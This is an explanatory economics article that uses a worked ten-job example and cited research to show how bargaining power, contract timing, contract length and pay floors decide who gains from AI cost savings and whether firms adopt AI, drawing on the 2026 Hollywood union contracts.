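# How bargaining rules divide the gains from AI and affect whether firms adopt it

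## What workers and firms bargain over when AI cuts costs

A firm makes a productivity gain when it produces more for the same cost, or the same amount for less. Artificial intelligence (AI) can bring such a gain by helping people work faster or by doing a task in place of a person. Competition, taxes and contracts determine who keeps the gain, and a contract between workers and their employer can also determine whether the firm uses AI at all. Unions bargained over machines on the docks and in coal mines long before AI, and Hollywood's unions bargained over AI in their 2026 contracts.

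### A firm with ten jobs

Suppose a firm has 10 jobs to fill for the length of one contract. A person costs 100 per job. AI that does the same work costs 30 per job, plus a one-time setup cost of 300.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten jobs | 1,000 | 300 |
| Setting up | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |
| Full cost per job | 100 | 60 |

AI saves the firm 700 before the set-up cost of 300 (the gross saving) and 400 after it (the net saving). A firm with only four such jobs would have no reason to buy AI, because it would pay 420 for AI against 400 for people. A firm that does buy AI spends the 300 before it saves anything, so workers who can reopen the deal afterwards may claim part of the return. Economists use the term "hold-up" for the underinvestment that results from this risk.

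The example treats AI only as a cheaper way to do existing work. But when Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, the executives reported gains that came mainly from innovation and new demand, and less from cost cutting. A firm can share extra revenue with its workers just as it can share a saving, but it has less reason to replace anyone where AI mostly brings in revenue.

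### Who can end up with the 400

Higher output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter working time, more profit or fewer jobs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists these outcomes and names competition, ownership, taxation and collective bargaining among the factors that determine which ones occur.

If nothing else intervenes, the owners keep the 400 as profit, though perhaps not for long. Rivals that install the same AI can cut their prices, which passes the saving to customers, although a firm with market power can keep more of it. The company that sells the AI may also take part of the saving. If it had no serious competitor, it could raise its price from 30 per job to just under 70. AI would then cost the firm almost 1,000 in all, and nearly the whole 400 would go to the supplier. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the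 Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, warns that concentrated ownership of the most advanced models could turn a few suppliers into "toll roads" across the economy. Supplier profits are still modest beside what suppliers spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the AI developer Anthropic's stock-market filing to put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

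The best available estimate of pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that workers receive as higher pay, is low. Makridis and Johnston, writing in ProMarket in 2026, compared US industries between 2017 and 2024 by how exposed their mix of occupations made them to generative AI. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with about 10 percent more output, 3.9 percent more employment and 4.8 percent more total pay. Since pay makes up around 60 percent of output in these industries, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Most of that went to additional staff. By the same figures, pay per worker rose by less than 1 percent, while output per worker rose by nearly 6 percent.

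The 29-cent figure depends on the estimated effect on output. The abstract of the working paper *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) gives an output effect of 7 percent, which would raise the workers' part to about 41 cents if total pay were unchanged. The effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT. Johnston and Makridis credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, but something else that favored the same industries after the pandemic could account for part of the effects.

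Workers' share of US income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Gregory Daco, an EY-Parthenon economist interviewed for the article, attributes the productivity growth behind that fall mostly to older automation and cost discipline rather than to AI. A smaller share need not mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where labor's share is above a certain level, more automation lowers the share but raises the average wage. It also allows for wages to fall in some sectors, and those are the sectors where people bargain hardest over automation.

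Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, points to the years from 1947 to 1973, when US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year and living standards rose for most of the population. He gives unions most of the credit; in the 1950s roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged to one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining position have held pay down, and that technology has had little to do with it. The example suggests that the effects of policy and technology are harder to separate than this, because AI itself changes workers' bargaining position.

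### How a bargain splits a surplus

In a wage bargain, each side's outside option is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. For a worker, this is another job or unemployment benefit; for a firm, it is whatever the firm can earn with the job unfilled or filled some other way. The surplus is the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would have without it. Workers' bargaining power, β, is the share of the surplus they receive, between 0 and 1.

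Nash bargaining, the standard model, named after the mathematician John Nash, gives each side its outside option plus a fixed share of the surplus. For the worker:

pay = worker's outside option + β × surplus

surplus = value of the work − worker's outside option − firm's outside option

Suppose the work in each of the ten jobs is worth 160 to the firm, a worker could get 40 elsewhere, an unfilled job earns the firm nothing, and β is one half. The surplus from each job is 160 − 40 = 120, and pay is 40 + ½ × 120 = 100, the figure in the table.

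Now suppose the firm can buy an AI system that does the job at a full cost of 60. If the talks fail, the firm can use the AI and earn 100. Its outside option rises from 0 to 100, so the surplus shrinks to 160 − 40 − 100 = 20, and pay falls to 40 + 10 = 50. The firm keeps the worker and doesn't buy the AI, because a wage of 50 is less than the AI's cost of 60.

Once AI is the firm's fallback, the value of the work, 160, no longer affects the result. The surplus is the gap between what AI costs, 60, and what the worker could get elsewhere, 40. Even workers with all the bargaining power (β = 1) could not get more than 60. Unions that face automation therefore bargain over rules as well as pay, because a rule, unlike a tougher stance on wages, can take away the firm's fallback.

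If the firm would pay at most 60, a worker who could earn 80 elsewhere leaves and the firm installs AI, while a worker whose alternative is worth 40 stays at lower pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how lower pay slows automation across a whole economy. Displaced workers push wages down, which reduces the savings from automation, so firms automate less. The people who keep their jobs then earn little more than the machines would cost. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace perfectly end up with a wage equal to the price of AI.

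In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) model AI as output the firm can produce even if a position stays empty. In their model, workers' later wages fall while the firm's profit rises. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School illustrated the same effect to Quartz with the example of a junior lawyer who could once demand 20 percent of the hours she billed. She now bills more and takes 10 percent, "because if you demand anything more, there's AI."

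### Does the threat lower pay in practice?

Evidence on whether the threat of automation lowers wages is mixed. Using US survey data and an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation, Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that the threat alone lowers wages, and lowers them more where unions are stronger. The model predicts this because each extra 1 in the firm's outside option cuts pay by β, so workers who had won a larger share of the surplus lose more. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied the spread of industrial robots in German manufacturing from 1998 to 2018 and found mostly insignificant effects on employers' power over wages. The one clear increase in that power, for routine workers in East Germany, was in areas with weaker unions, the reverse of Arnoud's pattern, and it was not statistically significant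 under the stricter standard errors that his method calls for. Where AI can work without people, Makridis and Johnston report no significant change in employment and a slight fall in total pay. The threat would produce this pattern, though the fall in pay is far smaller than the halving in the example.

A more basic difficulty is that workers' fallback in unemployment seems to affect pay much less than the Nash split implies. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studies four Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. Better benefits improve a worker's fallback, and the model predicted that pay would rise by 24 to 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefit. It rose by less than one cent. The reforms did not change the firm's fallback, however, which is the one AI affects.

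In one rival model that Jäger and colleagues consider, the threat is to drag out the talks rather than to walk away. AI would still matter in that model because it changes the cost of a dispute. *Unions and robots* points out that a strike costs an employer less when machines can keep working through it. The effect therefore has the same direction in both models, but its size differs, so the 50 in the example is best read as illustrating only the direction.

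Jäger and colleagues also estimate that a realistic value for β is about 0.1, well below the one half used above. Their estimate averages studies of how pay responds when a particular firm becomes more productive.

### Who bargains

A worker can bargain alone, or a union can bargain with a single firm or with an association of employers for a whole sector, as German unions commonly do by industry and region. An employer that has signed a union contract, and so must follow it, is called a signatory. Union contracts cover roughly 82 percent of workers in Denmark and 12 percent in the United States, according to Makridis and Johnston.

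In the model of *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), workers can claim more by bargaining together than one at a time, because a firm whose collective talks fail loses its entire workforce and has to rehire from nothing. AI reduces that advantage. If one of the ten workers walks out before the firm has set up AI, replacing that person alone with AI would cost 330, so the firm's threat to do it isn't credible. If all ten walk out, the firm can replace them for 60 each. After the firm has paid for the set-up, it can replace any single worker for 30.

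### Rules that change the split

A compensation floor is a minimum payment, either for a person's work or for using AI in place of a person. A floor on human pay can keep the human cost of 100 from falling, which preserves the saving that gives the firm a reason to automate. A floor on AI use adds to the AI cost of 30 and shrinks that saving.

A residual is a payment owed to workers whenever a finished work is used or earns money. It ties part of their income to the work's later earnings, so the firm owes little if the work fails and more if it succeeds.

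A use restriction bans AI for some work or allows it only under conditions such as consent, notice or human review. A firm that needs its workers' consent cannot switch to AI if talks fail, so the restriction directly limits its outside option.

The consent rule can affect both who gains from AI and whether the firm adopts it. Suppose the firm could move all ten people to other work worth 100 each. Without the rule, it installs AI and keeps the 400 it saves. With the rule, it can gain this surplus only if the workers agree, and they get a share β of it, which is 200 if β is one half and 40 if β is 0.1. If the ten would instead drop to jobs paying 40, they would lose 600 between them, more than the firm would save. The firm would then be unwilling to pay enough to win their consent, so it would not install AI.

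Unions also sell firms the right to automate for a one-time or guaranteed payment, called a buyout, and they bargain over the data used to train the AI. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* (2026) collects AI clauses from agreements in different countries and sectors. In *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, calls on employers to share the gains as higher wages, better work or shorter hours.

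Every such rule affects both who gets the 400 and whether the firm adopts AI at all, and a better result on one can mean a worse result on the other. An OECD working paper, *Automation and occupational wage trends*, links falling bargaining coverage to weaker relative pay growth in jobs that machines can do. It also finds signs that holding up pay in those jobs increasingly means having fewer of them.

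A rule can have one or more of three effects. It may slow risky uses of AI, for example by keeping a person in a job where the system's mistakes would hurt someone. It may only move money, so that the firm still installs the AI but part of the 400 goes to the workers. Or it may shift the work to a firm that never signed and can do the ten jobs for 600. Economists call this last effect leakage, meaning the part of a cut in covered activity that reappears at firms the rule does not cover.

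## Why the timing of the bargain decides whether firms invest

Hold-up depends on when the two sides bargain. The best time for workers to ask for a share is just after the firm has spent the 300 on set-up, when it can no longer back out.

### The same 300, before and after

Suppose, as in the consent example, that when AI takes over the ten people's jobs, the firm moves them to other work worth 100 each. Nobody loses pay, and the two sides bargain only over a bonus. Suppose also that the workers can stop the firm from using AI until they have a deal, for instance by striking. Without a deal, the ten keep doing the old work for 1,000.

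If the two sides settle the bonus before the firm spends anything, they bargain over a surplus of 400, which is the gross saving of 700 minus the set-up cost of 300. The workers get β × 400 and the firm gets (1 − β) × 400. The firm's share is positive for any β below 1, so it adopts AI.

If the firm buys first and bargains later, the 300 is gone whether or not the talks succeed. It no longer affects what a deal is worth, and the surplus is now 700. The firm keeps (1 − β) × 700 and has to recover the 300 out of that, so it buys only if

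(1 − β) × 700 > 300, which means β < 4/7, or about 0.57.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus settled before the purchase: workers | 200 | 240 |
| Bonus settled before the purchase: firm | 200 | 160 |
| Bonus settled after the purchase: workers | 350 | 420 |
| Bonus settled after the purchase: firm, less the 300 | 50 | −20 |
| Does the firm buy if the bonus comes later? | Yes | No |

At β = 0.5, workers do better by waiting to bargain until the firm has paid. At β = 0.6, the firm foresees a loss of 20 if they wait, so it doesn't buy, and workers get nothing instead of the 240 they could have had by bargaining first. They would gladly promise in advance to ask for only 240, but the firm knows they could get 420 once it has paid.

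*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) shows that, in general, investment is lower without binding contracts whenever the union has any power. This effect doesn't always appear in the example because the firm there faces an all-or-nothing choice. A firm that chooses among many projects drops the least profitable ones first. At β = 0.5 it needs a gross saving of 2 for every 1 it spends, and at β = 0.1, the value that Jäger and colleagues consider realistic, it needs 1.11. If workers' power is that low, hold-up stops only projects that would have been barely profitable without it. But a union that can shut down a new system may have much more power.

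Grout also showed that the firm behaves as if capital cost more than its price, by an amount that depends on the capital's resale value. In the example, the implied set-up cost is (300 − β × resale value) / (1 − β). With no resale value, the implied cost is 600 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.6 it is 750, which is more than the 700 the AI saves, so the firm would not buy. If the firm could resell the system for 100, the implied cost at β = 0.6 would be 600 and the firm would buy. Economists call the part of an investment that a firm cannot recover "sunk".

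A union's bargaining power can leave it worse off. In Grout's model, a union whose power exceeds a critical level would be better off with a binding contract. In the example, that level is 4/7.

Much of the cost of setting up AI is sunk, because the firm cannot resell the work of fitting software to its records or retraining its staff. But if the supplier charged 60 per job for a subscription the firm could cancel, and nothing for set-up, the firm would have no money at stake before the talks and would adopt AI at any β below 1. The supplier would carry the risk of a strike, which it can bear more easily if it can sell the same system to other customers.

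The derivation fails if workers cannot stop the AI by striking. Having paid for the system then gives the firm leverage, because replacing a worker now costs 30 instead of 60. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) cites a 1988 model by Anderson and Devereux in which a firm deliberately commits to more capital to get a lower union wage. The US actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargained over this point in 2026. Its new contract bars producers from replacing striking performers with their digital replicas, which are AI-made versions of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The clause keeps a strike costly for the studios even after they have paid to make the replicas.

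### Bargaining over pay alone, or over pay and jobs

Many unions bargain over pay and leave the firm to decide how many people to employ and what equipment to use. Economists call this arrangement "right-to-manage" and usually trace the model to *Unions, Real Wages and Employment in Britain 1951-79* (Nickell and Andrews, 1983). In its extreme version, the union sets the wage alone. In the rival model, efficient bargaining, the two sides settle pay and the number of jobs together. The standard statement of this model is *Wage bargaining and employment* (McDonald and Solow, 1992), a reprint of a 1981 article.

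In a variant of the example, the firm rents its AI with no set-up charge. The AI can do five routine jobs for 60 each and five harder jobs for 110 each. The workers could earn 40 elsewhere. The union sets one wage for all of them, and the firm keeps a worker in each job where AI is no cheaper.

At a wage of 60, all ten people keep their jobs and each earns 20 more than they could elsewhere, for a total gain of 200. At a wage of 110, only the five people in the harder jobs stay, but each earns 70 more than they could elsewhere, for a total gain of 350. A union that maximizes its members' total gain therefore chooses 110. The firm then pays 550 in wages and 300 for AI, or 850 in total.

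Both sides would do better if the firm kept all ten people at 80 each. The firm would pay 800 instead of 850, and the workers would gain 400 instead of 350. The combined gain of 100 arises because five people who could earn only 40 elsewhere would do work for which the firm now pays its AI supplier 60. The union cannot secure this deal by setting a wage of 80 alone, because the firm would then give the routine jobs to AI and pay only 700. The deal would also need a promise to keep all ten people.

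Andrews and Harrison (1997) make the general point in *Testing for Efficient Contracts in Unionized Labour Markets* that if the union values employment and the firm chooses it alone, the two sides miss some gains they could have shared. "Efficient" here means efficient only for the firm and the union, and an efficient deal doesn't always involve less AI. If the five people in routine jobs could earn 100 elsewhere, the best joint deal would give those jobs to AI.

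Explicit deals on the number of jobs are nevertheless rare. *Price competition and the effects of labour union on innovation* (Basak, 2021) cites a survey by the economist Andrew Oswald in which two of 19 American unions and three of 18 British ones said they normally negotiated over the number of jobs. *Work Rules, Featherbedding, and Pareto-Optimal Union-Management Bargaining* (Johnson, 1986) gives the usual explanation. A promise about jobs has to depend on business conditions, which the employer knows better than the union does, and the employer has a strong incentive to cheat, since breaking the promise in the example would save the firm 100.

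Unions therefore bargain over things they can check, such as the number of workers per machine or the pace of work. McDonald and Solow conjectured that a bargain over pay and crew size would come close to the efficient one, but *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark, 1990) showed that this is not true in general. Johnson found that the result is usually closer to that of bargaining over pay alone, since a firm that must put two people on every machine can still buy fewer machines. In his model, the two sides agree to "featherbedding", the hiring of people with nothing useful to do, only if the firm has no alternative technology that would put the extra people to use and the union values jobs far more than pay.

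Bargaining over pay and jobs together doesn't prevent hold-up if it happens after the firm has invested. *Unions and investment in intangible capital* (Cardullo and Sulis, 2023) explains that a long-term contract covering pay, jobs and the investment itself would prevent it. Under such a contract, a union that is indifferent to risk has no reason to push investment below its efficient level, and its power affects only its share of the surplus.

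Right-to-manage has an advantage here because the two sides bargain only over pay. Dowrick and Spencer found that a new technology can then raise or lower the wage, so the union need not reduce the firm's return. The risk of losing jobs restrains the union's pay demands. Grout's result that unions always discourage investment depends on the two sides bargaining over both pay and jobs after the firm has invested.

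### When unions want the new technology

In the hold-up calculation, workers are happy for the firm to use the AI and bargain only over money, but real unions vary in whether they accept new technology. Dowrick and Spencer report a 1984 British survey of 775 plants, in which union representatives strongly resisted technical change at 6 percent of plants, slightly resisted it at 27 percent, and favored it at the remaining two-thirds.

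A union can even speed up adoption unintentionally, because high pay makes saving labor more worthwhile. Tauman and Weiss (1987), in *Labor Unions and the Adoption of New Technology*, examined when this effect dominates in an industry with a few firms, some of them unionized. Unionization can encourage adoption if the technology is a mild improvement and demand for the product is either high enough or insensitive enough to price. It can do so even when demand is low if the possibility of new firms entering the industry leads the union to moderate its wage demands.

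Dowrick and Spencer asked when the union's members gain, starting from how strongly the firm's demand for labor responds to its cost. Suppose a tool makes each worker 10 percent more productive and the wage stays the same. A given amount of work now costs the firm about 9 percent less. If the firm responds by having 15 percent more work done, it needs about 5 percent more people. If it has only 5 percent more work done, it needs about 5 percent fewer. With a fixed wage, a union at a single firm gains from the tool if the elasticity of labor demand is above one and loses if it is below one. An elasticity of one means that a 1 percent fall in the wage would lead the firm to employ 1 percent more people.

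This is why it matters whom a union represents. A union at one firm can welcome a tool that helps its employer take sales from rivals. An industry-wide union also represents the people who lose work at those rivals, so it is more likely to object. Six of eight industry-level estimates in a survey by Daniel Hamermesh, which Dowrick and Spencer cite, put the elasticity of labor demand below 0.5. Dowrick and Spencer also expect a craft union, which organizes one occupation, to be more cautious than a union of everyone at the firm, because an employer cannot easily do without the craft's work and demand for it therefore responds less to its cost.

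Unions oppose labor-saving technology less when they bargain over pay, because they can win a raise in return for lost jobs. In a version of the model with linear demand, a union that maximizes its members' total gain over what they could earn elsewhere always benefits from a labor-saving tool. A union can lose only if it puts more weight on jobs than that union does, and most of the studies Dowrick and Spencer cite from John Pencavel's survey found that unions do. *Globalization and Union Opposition to Technological Change* finds the same two conditions for union opposition, inelastic demand for labor and a strong preference for jobs over pay.

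Dowrick and Spencer found no systematic link between a union's bargaining power and its attitude to investment. Bargaining power determines how much a union can take from an investment, but whether it wants the investment depends on its fear of job loss. They therefore expect unions to be more welcoming when members have unemployment insurance or a union scheme that shares income among them. They suggest that opposition could be kept low either by firm-level unions in competitive industries, as in the United States, or by national bargaining with insurance and retraining, as in Sweden.

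Their model fits AI tools that make each worker more productive, so that higher sales can create more work for people. It fits less well when AI does a whole job by itself, because higher sales then mean more work for the AI. In the running example, the firm needs ten jobs done whatever they cost, so AI cannot create more. A union that cared about jobs would therefore resist AI unless the ten people had other jobs to go to.

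The timing problem also applies to the firm's promises. Dowrick and Spencer assume that the firm installs the technology first and bargains over pay afterwards, because neither side can commit in advance. A union that accepts AI in return for a raise may lose the raise once the AI is running. In the earlier example, pay fell from 100 to 50 when AI became the firm's fallback. Workers who foresee this have a reason to block AI even when it could make both sides better off.

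### One firm or a whole sector

Haucap and Wey (2004), in *Unionisation Structures and Innovation Incentives*, compared three ways of setting wages in an industry. Firms have the strongest incentive to invest when an industry union sets one wage for all of them, a weaker incentive when wages are set separately at each firm, and the weakest when an industry union sets a different wage for each firm.

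The uniform wage works like a contract signed in advance. A firm that installs AI while its rivals do not still pays the same rate, so it keeps the whole 400. Pagel and Wey note that this limit on wage demands can benefit unions too, because firms invest more when they are less worried that unions will demand higher wages afterward. An industry union that sets a separate wage for each firm can demand more from whichever firm has just become more productive. A union at a single firm would like to do the same, but if it asks for too much, rivals take the firm's sales and its members lose work.

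The ranking depends on how firms compete. Haucap and Wey model two firms that compete on quantity, and an industry union that sets a separate wage for each firm comes last in their ranking. Basak models two firms that compete on price and finds that this kind of union encourages more innovation than firm-level unions do if the workers' reservation wage, the least they would accept, is high. At lower reservation wages, firm-level unions encourage more innovation.

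Combined with Dowrick and Spencer's results, this means that an industry-wide union with one wage gives each firm the strongest reason to buy AI and is also the type of union most likely to object. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the union can block the purchase. A uniform wage has other drawbacks. Azkarate-Askasua and Zerecero (2025), in *Union and Firm Labor Market Power*, fitted a right-to-manage model to data on French manufacturing firms and found that firm-level unions raise output slightly, while a sector-wide minimum wage lowers it. The minimum leads the least productive firms to turn workers away and draws workers from the most productive firms to middling ones.

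### Making the promise hold

A long contract is the most direct remedy. If it fixes the terms for as long as the investment pays off, the workers cannot reopen them, and the two sides again divide 400. One-time payments for the right to automate, covered in "Contracts that sold the right to automate", have a similar effect.

Reputation can replace a contract if the same parties expect to meet again. Suppose β = 0.6 and a new investment of 300 comes up in every contract period. Workers who keep their word get 240 each time. Workers who break it get 420 once and then nothing, because the firm stops investing. Workers do better by keeping their word as long as they value a gain in the next period at 43 percent or more of the same gain now. Cardullo and Sulis note that union members may discount the future more heavily than shareholders do, because members have no stake in the union that they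 can sell. AI makes this worse because people who expect to be replaced, or to retire, before the next contract have little reason to protect a relationship they won't be part of.

A profit share can also work if the two sides subtract the cost of the investment before dividing the saving. If the workers get 60 percent of the saving net of the 300 cost, they receive 240 and the firm keeps 160. If they get 60 percent of the gross saving, they receive 420 and the firm loses 20, just as if they had bargained late. Sharing the net saving requires figures that both sides trust. Halac, an economist who models hold-up in long relationships, notes that the other party may see new equipment but be unable to judge the savings or the firm's net profit, and that the firm partly controls what it reveals. If the firm overstated its set-up cost as 500, the net saving would appear to be 200, and the workers'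 60 percent would fall to 120.

### Four years instead of three

In 2026, Hollywood's writers and actors both accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones. Members of the Writers Guild of America approved theirs on April 24, and the actors ratified theirs on June 4 with more than 90 percent of the votes in favor, on a turnout of about 19 percent. The longer contracts give the industry extra labor stability after the strikes of 2023, according to Dalton (2026) in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

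The example can show how much an extra year of the contract matters. Suppose the AI lasts four years and saves 175 a year, and the contract lets the firm use it and fixes pay until renewal, when the workers take 60% of the remaining savings. A firm that buys at the start of a three-year contract keeps 525 during the contract and 70 of the last year's 175, which leaves 295 after the set-up cost of 300. Under a four-year contract, it keeps all 700 and is left with 400.

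The firm buys the system in both cases. The extra year moves 105 from the workers to the firm, but it changes the decision only for a system that costs between 595 and 700 to set up. A firm whose AI pays for itself in less than two years, as this one does, gets most of the protection it needs from a three-year contract. That protection shrinks as the contract nears its end. If the firm bought just before renewal, it would keep only 280 of the 700 in gains and would not recover the 300 it spent.

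A long contract can hurt workers because AI changes while the terms do not. If the running cost fell from 30 to 10 per job halfway through the four years, the firm would save a further 100, and the workers would have no claim on that saving until renewal. A long contract can also hurt the firm, since a restriction that made sense in 2026 may be a nuisance by 2029. Cardullo and Sulis mention that commitments are generally hard to maintain when the future is uncertain and one side knows more than the other.

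The writers' terms run from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) says most minimum payments rise by 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, which compounds to about 11 percent. The actors get 3 percent a year, which compounds to between 12 and 13 percent. TheWrap compares the actors' raises with the 7, 4 and 3.5 percent in the three-year contract they won after their 2023 strike.

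Health insurance is the largest item on the WGA's list. The guild projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to its health fund over the four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Much of the rest comes from a parental leave fund that had been collecting more than it paid out. The last time the guild sought more money for the health fund, in 2017, it expected to gain $66 million over three years. But from 2027 members will pay higher premiums and out-of-pocket costs, and they will need to earn more to qualify for coverage.

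The studios pay into the fund mainly as a percentage of writers' earnings, up to a cap, and none of the money depends on what they save with AI. The rate rises from 13 to 16.75 percent by the second year. If AI led studios to hire fewer writers, contributions would fall with the payroll, and the guild could not renegotiate the rate before 2030.

The WGA says the deal keeps all the AI protections it won in 2023 and adds one. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for the writers. This leaves one subject open to discussion while the rest of the contract is settled, but the guild lacks the blocking power that let the workers in the example claim part of the 700.

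## Pay floors for people and pay floors for AI

A compensation floor on human pay makes AI more attractive to firms. Unions often also want a floor on payments for AI use, which makes hiring people more attractive, but the combination still favors AI unless the second floor is large enough to offset the first.

### When a floor on human pay brings in AI

In the running example, AI can do each job for a total of 60. Once the firm can fall back on AI, each worker's pay drops from 100 to 50. A floor of 55 raises pay by 5 without eliminating any jobs, because 55 is still less than 60. It only moves 50 from the firm to the ten workers. At a floor of 65, the firm installs AI, and the AI supplier gets the business. The firm then pays 600 instead of the 500 it would have paid without the floor, and each worker leaves for a job paying 40 instead of 50. The firm and the ten workers as a group each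 lose 100.

The firm will pay a person no more than the price of AI, and that price can fall during a contract. If the running cost fell from 30 to 10 per job before the firm had bought AI, the full cost per job, including set-up, would be 40, and a floor of 55 would eliminate ten jobs. Lowering the floor afterwards would not bring them back, because once the firm has spent the 300 on set-up, AI costs it only 10 per job, and nobody who can earn 40 elsewhere will work for that.

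The ceiling is lower at larger firms because they spread the set-up cost over more jobs. AI costs 60 per job at a firm with ten jobs but 36 at a firm with fifty. The same floor of 65 would therefore lead firms with nine or more such jobs to automate, but not smaller firms.

### What minimum wages have done

Minimum wages are the best-studied floors on human pay. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US household survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study how minimum wages affect jobs that machines can do. They looked at workers with no more than a high school diploma and scored each occupation by how much routine work it involved relative to manual and abstract work. They counted the highest-scoring third of low-skilled employment as automatable. They then compared changes in the automatable share of each industry's low-skilled jobs with changes in the state's minimum wage,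 treating the urban and rural parts of each state separately.

The elasticity was −0.10, so a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage lowered the automatable share by about 1 percent, from an average of 30 percent to about 29.7 percent. In manufacturing, where the share averaged 41 percent, the elasticity was −0.18. In a brief on an earlier draft, Lordan and Neumark estimated that a one-dollar increase in the minimum wage lowered the share by 0.43 percentage points overall and 0.99 points in manufacturing.

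These averages are small, but low-skilled workers who started out in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work in the next period if the minimum wage had gone up. The effect was larger for the oldest and youngest workers, for women and for Black workers. Some higher-skilled workers in the same industries gained opportunities, perhaps because firms needed people to look after the machines.

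The study's main weakness is that it has no data on machines. The automatable share could also fall because businesses that rely on routine work raised their prices and sold less. Other studies of jobs found similar patterns, though. Lordan (2019), in *People versus machines in the UK*, repeated the analysis for Britain and again found that a higher minimum wage reduced the share of automatable jobs among low-skilled, low-wage workers. In the United States, Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found job losses from 1999 to 2009 in routine mental work but not in routine manual work. Phelan and Aaronson (2020) later found that the losses had spread to manual work, and that the total loss associated with routine work was twice as large as in the decade before the financial crisis. Growth in jobs that involve dealing with people partly offset this loss.

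A more recent paper, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, measures robot adoption directly by linking US census records on manufacturers to customs data from 1992 to 2021. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised the likelihood of adopting robots by about 8 percent relative to the average rate. The most persuasive test compares firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line, which share a local economy but not a minimum wage. This test gave an increase of 8.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. These increases are relative, so if 1 percent of firms would have adopted robots anyway, a 10 percent higher minimum wage would raise that share to about 1.08 percent. The study identifies adopters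 by their imports, so it would miss a firm that bought its robots from an American dealer. It did not measure what happened to the workers.

Evidence from China fits a threshold. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* compares neighboring cities across provincial borders and finds that minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007 but a clear one from 2008 to 2012. A minimum wage below the cost of a robot should have no effect, and labor may have become more expensive than robots between the two periods. Freeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, found larger effects in industries with much routine work and at large firms, as expected given set-up costs. They also found that firms with robots went on to employ more people. Lichtenberg describes similar results for medium and large firms in Turkey after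 a 33.5 percent minimum wage increase in 2016, and for German plants with many routine manual workers after Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015.

The clearest contrary case is McDonald's. *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) uses wages and Big Mac prices from almost every US restaurant in the chain between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants facing higher minimum wages raised prices but did not adopt touch-screen ordering any faster. In the working-paper version, Ashenfelter and Jurajda estimate that a 10 percent higher minimum wage added about 1.4 percent to the price of a Big Mac. Higher prices could help a restaurant pay its staff, but it would still save money by switching to a cheaper machine. Higher wages may not have sped up adoption because the screens were worth installing at any of the wages in the study, or because they saved too little labor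 for the wage to matter.

A floor on human pay can even discourage automation if the machine needs low-paid people to run it. Phelan and Aaronson attribute this argument to a 2019 paper by Downey about technology that replaces mid-skilled workers. Suppose each job that AI takes over needs a quarter of a low-paid checker's time. If a new floor doubles the checker's pay from 40 to 80, AI's cost per job rises from 70 to 80, while the person it would replace still earns 100.

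Together, the studies support the direction of the effect in the example and suggest that it is modest for increases of the usual size. They cover low-paid workers and mostly older machines, so they give little guidance on how a studio or an advertiser would respond to higher union rates.

### The arithmetic of a floor on AI use

Now suppose the contract lets the firm use AI but charges it a fee for each job AI does. The firm will pay for AI only if AI's work is worth enough more than a person's:

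extra value needed = fee + cost of AI − human pay

| Fee per job | Cost of AI with the fee | Extra value needed to beat a person at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None (AI saves 40) |
| 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 (equal to human pay) | 160 | 60 |
| 150 (1.5 times human pay) | 210 | 110 |

A fee of 40 is enough to make using AI cost the same as hiring a person. If the fee equals human pay, the firm pays for both the AI and a person it does not use. It then gains from using AI only if the value AI adds over a person's work exceeds the cost of the AI itself.

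Tying the fee to human pay also removes the conflict between the two floors. If human pay rose from 100 to 120 and the fee stayed at 40, AI would again be 20 cheaper than a person. If the fee always equalled human pay, AI would still need to add 60 in extra value after the raise. With a fee of 1.5 times human pay, the raise would make AI less attractive, because the extra value needed would rise from 110 to 120. Once the firm has paid for the set-up, the cost of AI excluding the fee falls from 60 to 30 per job, so the extra value needed falls by 30 in every case.

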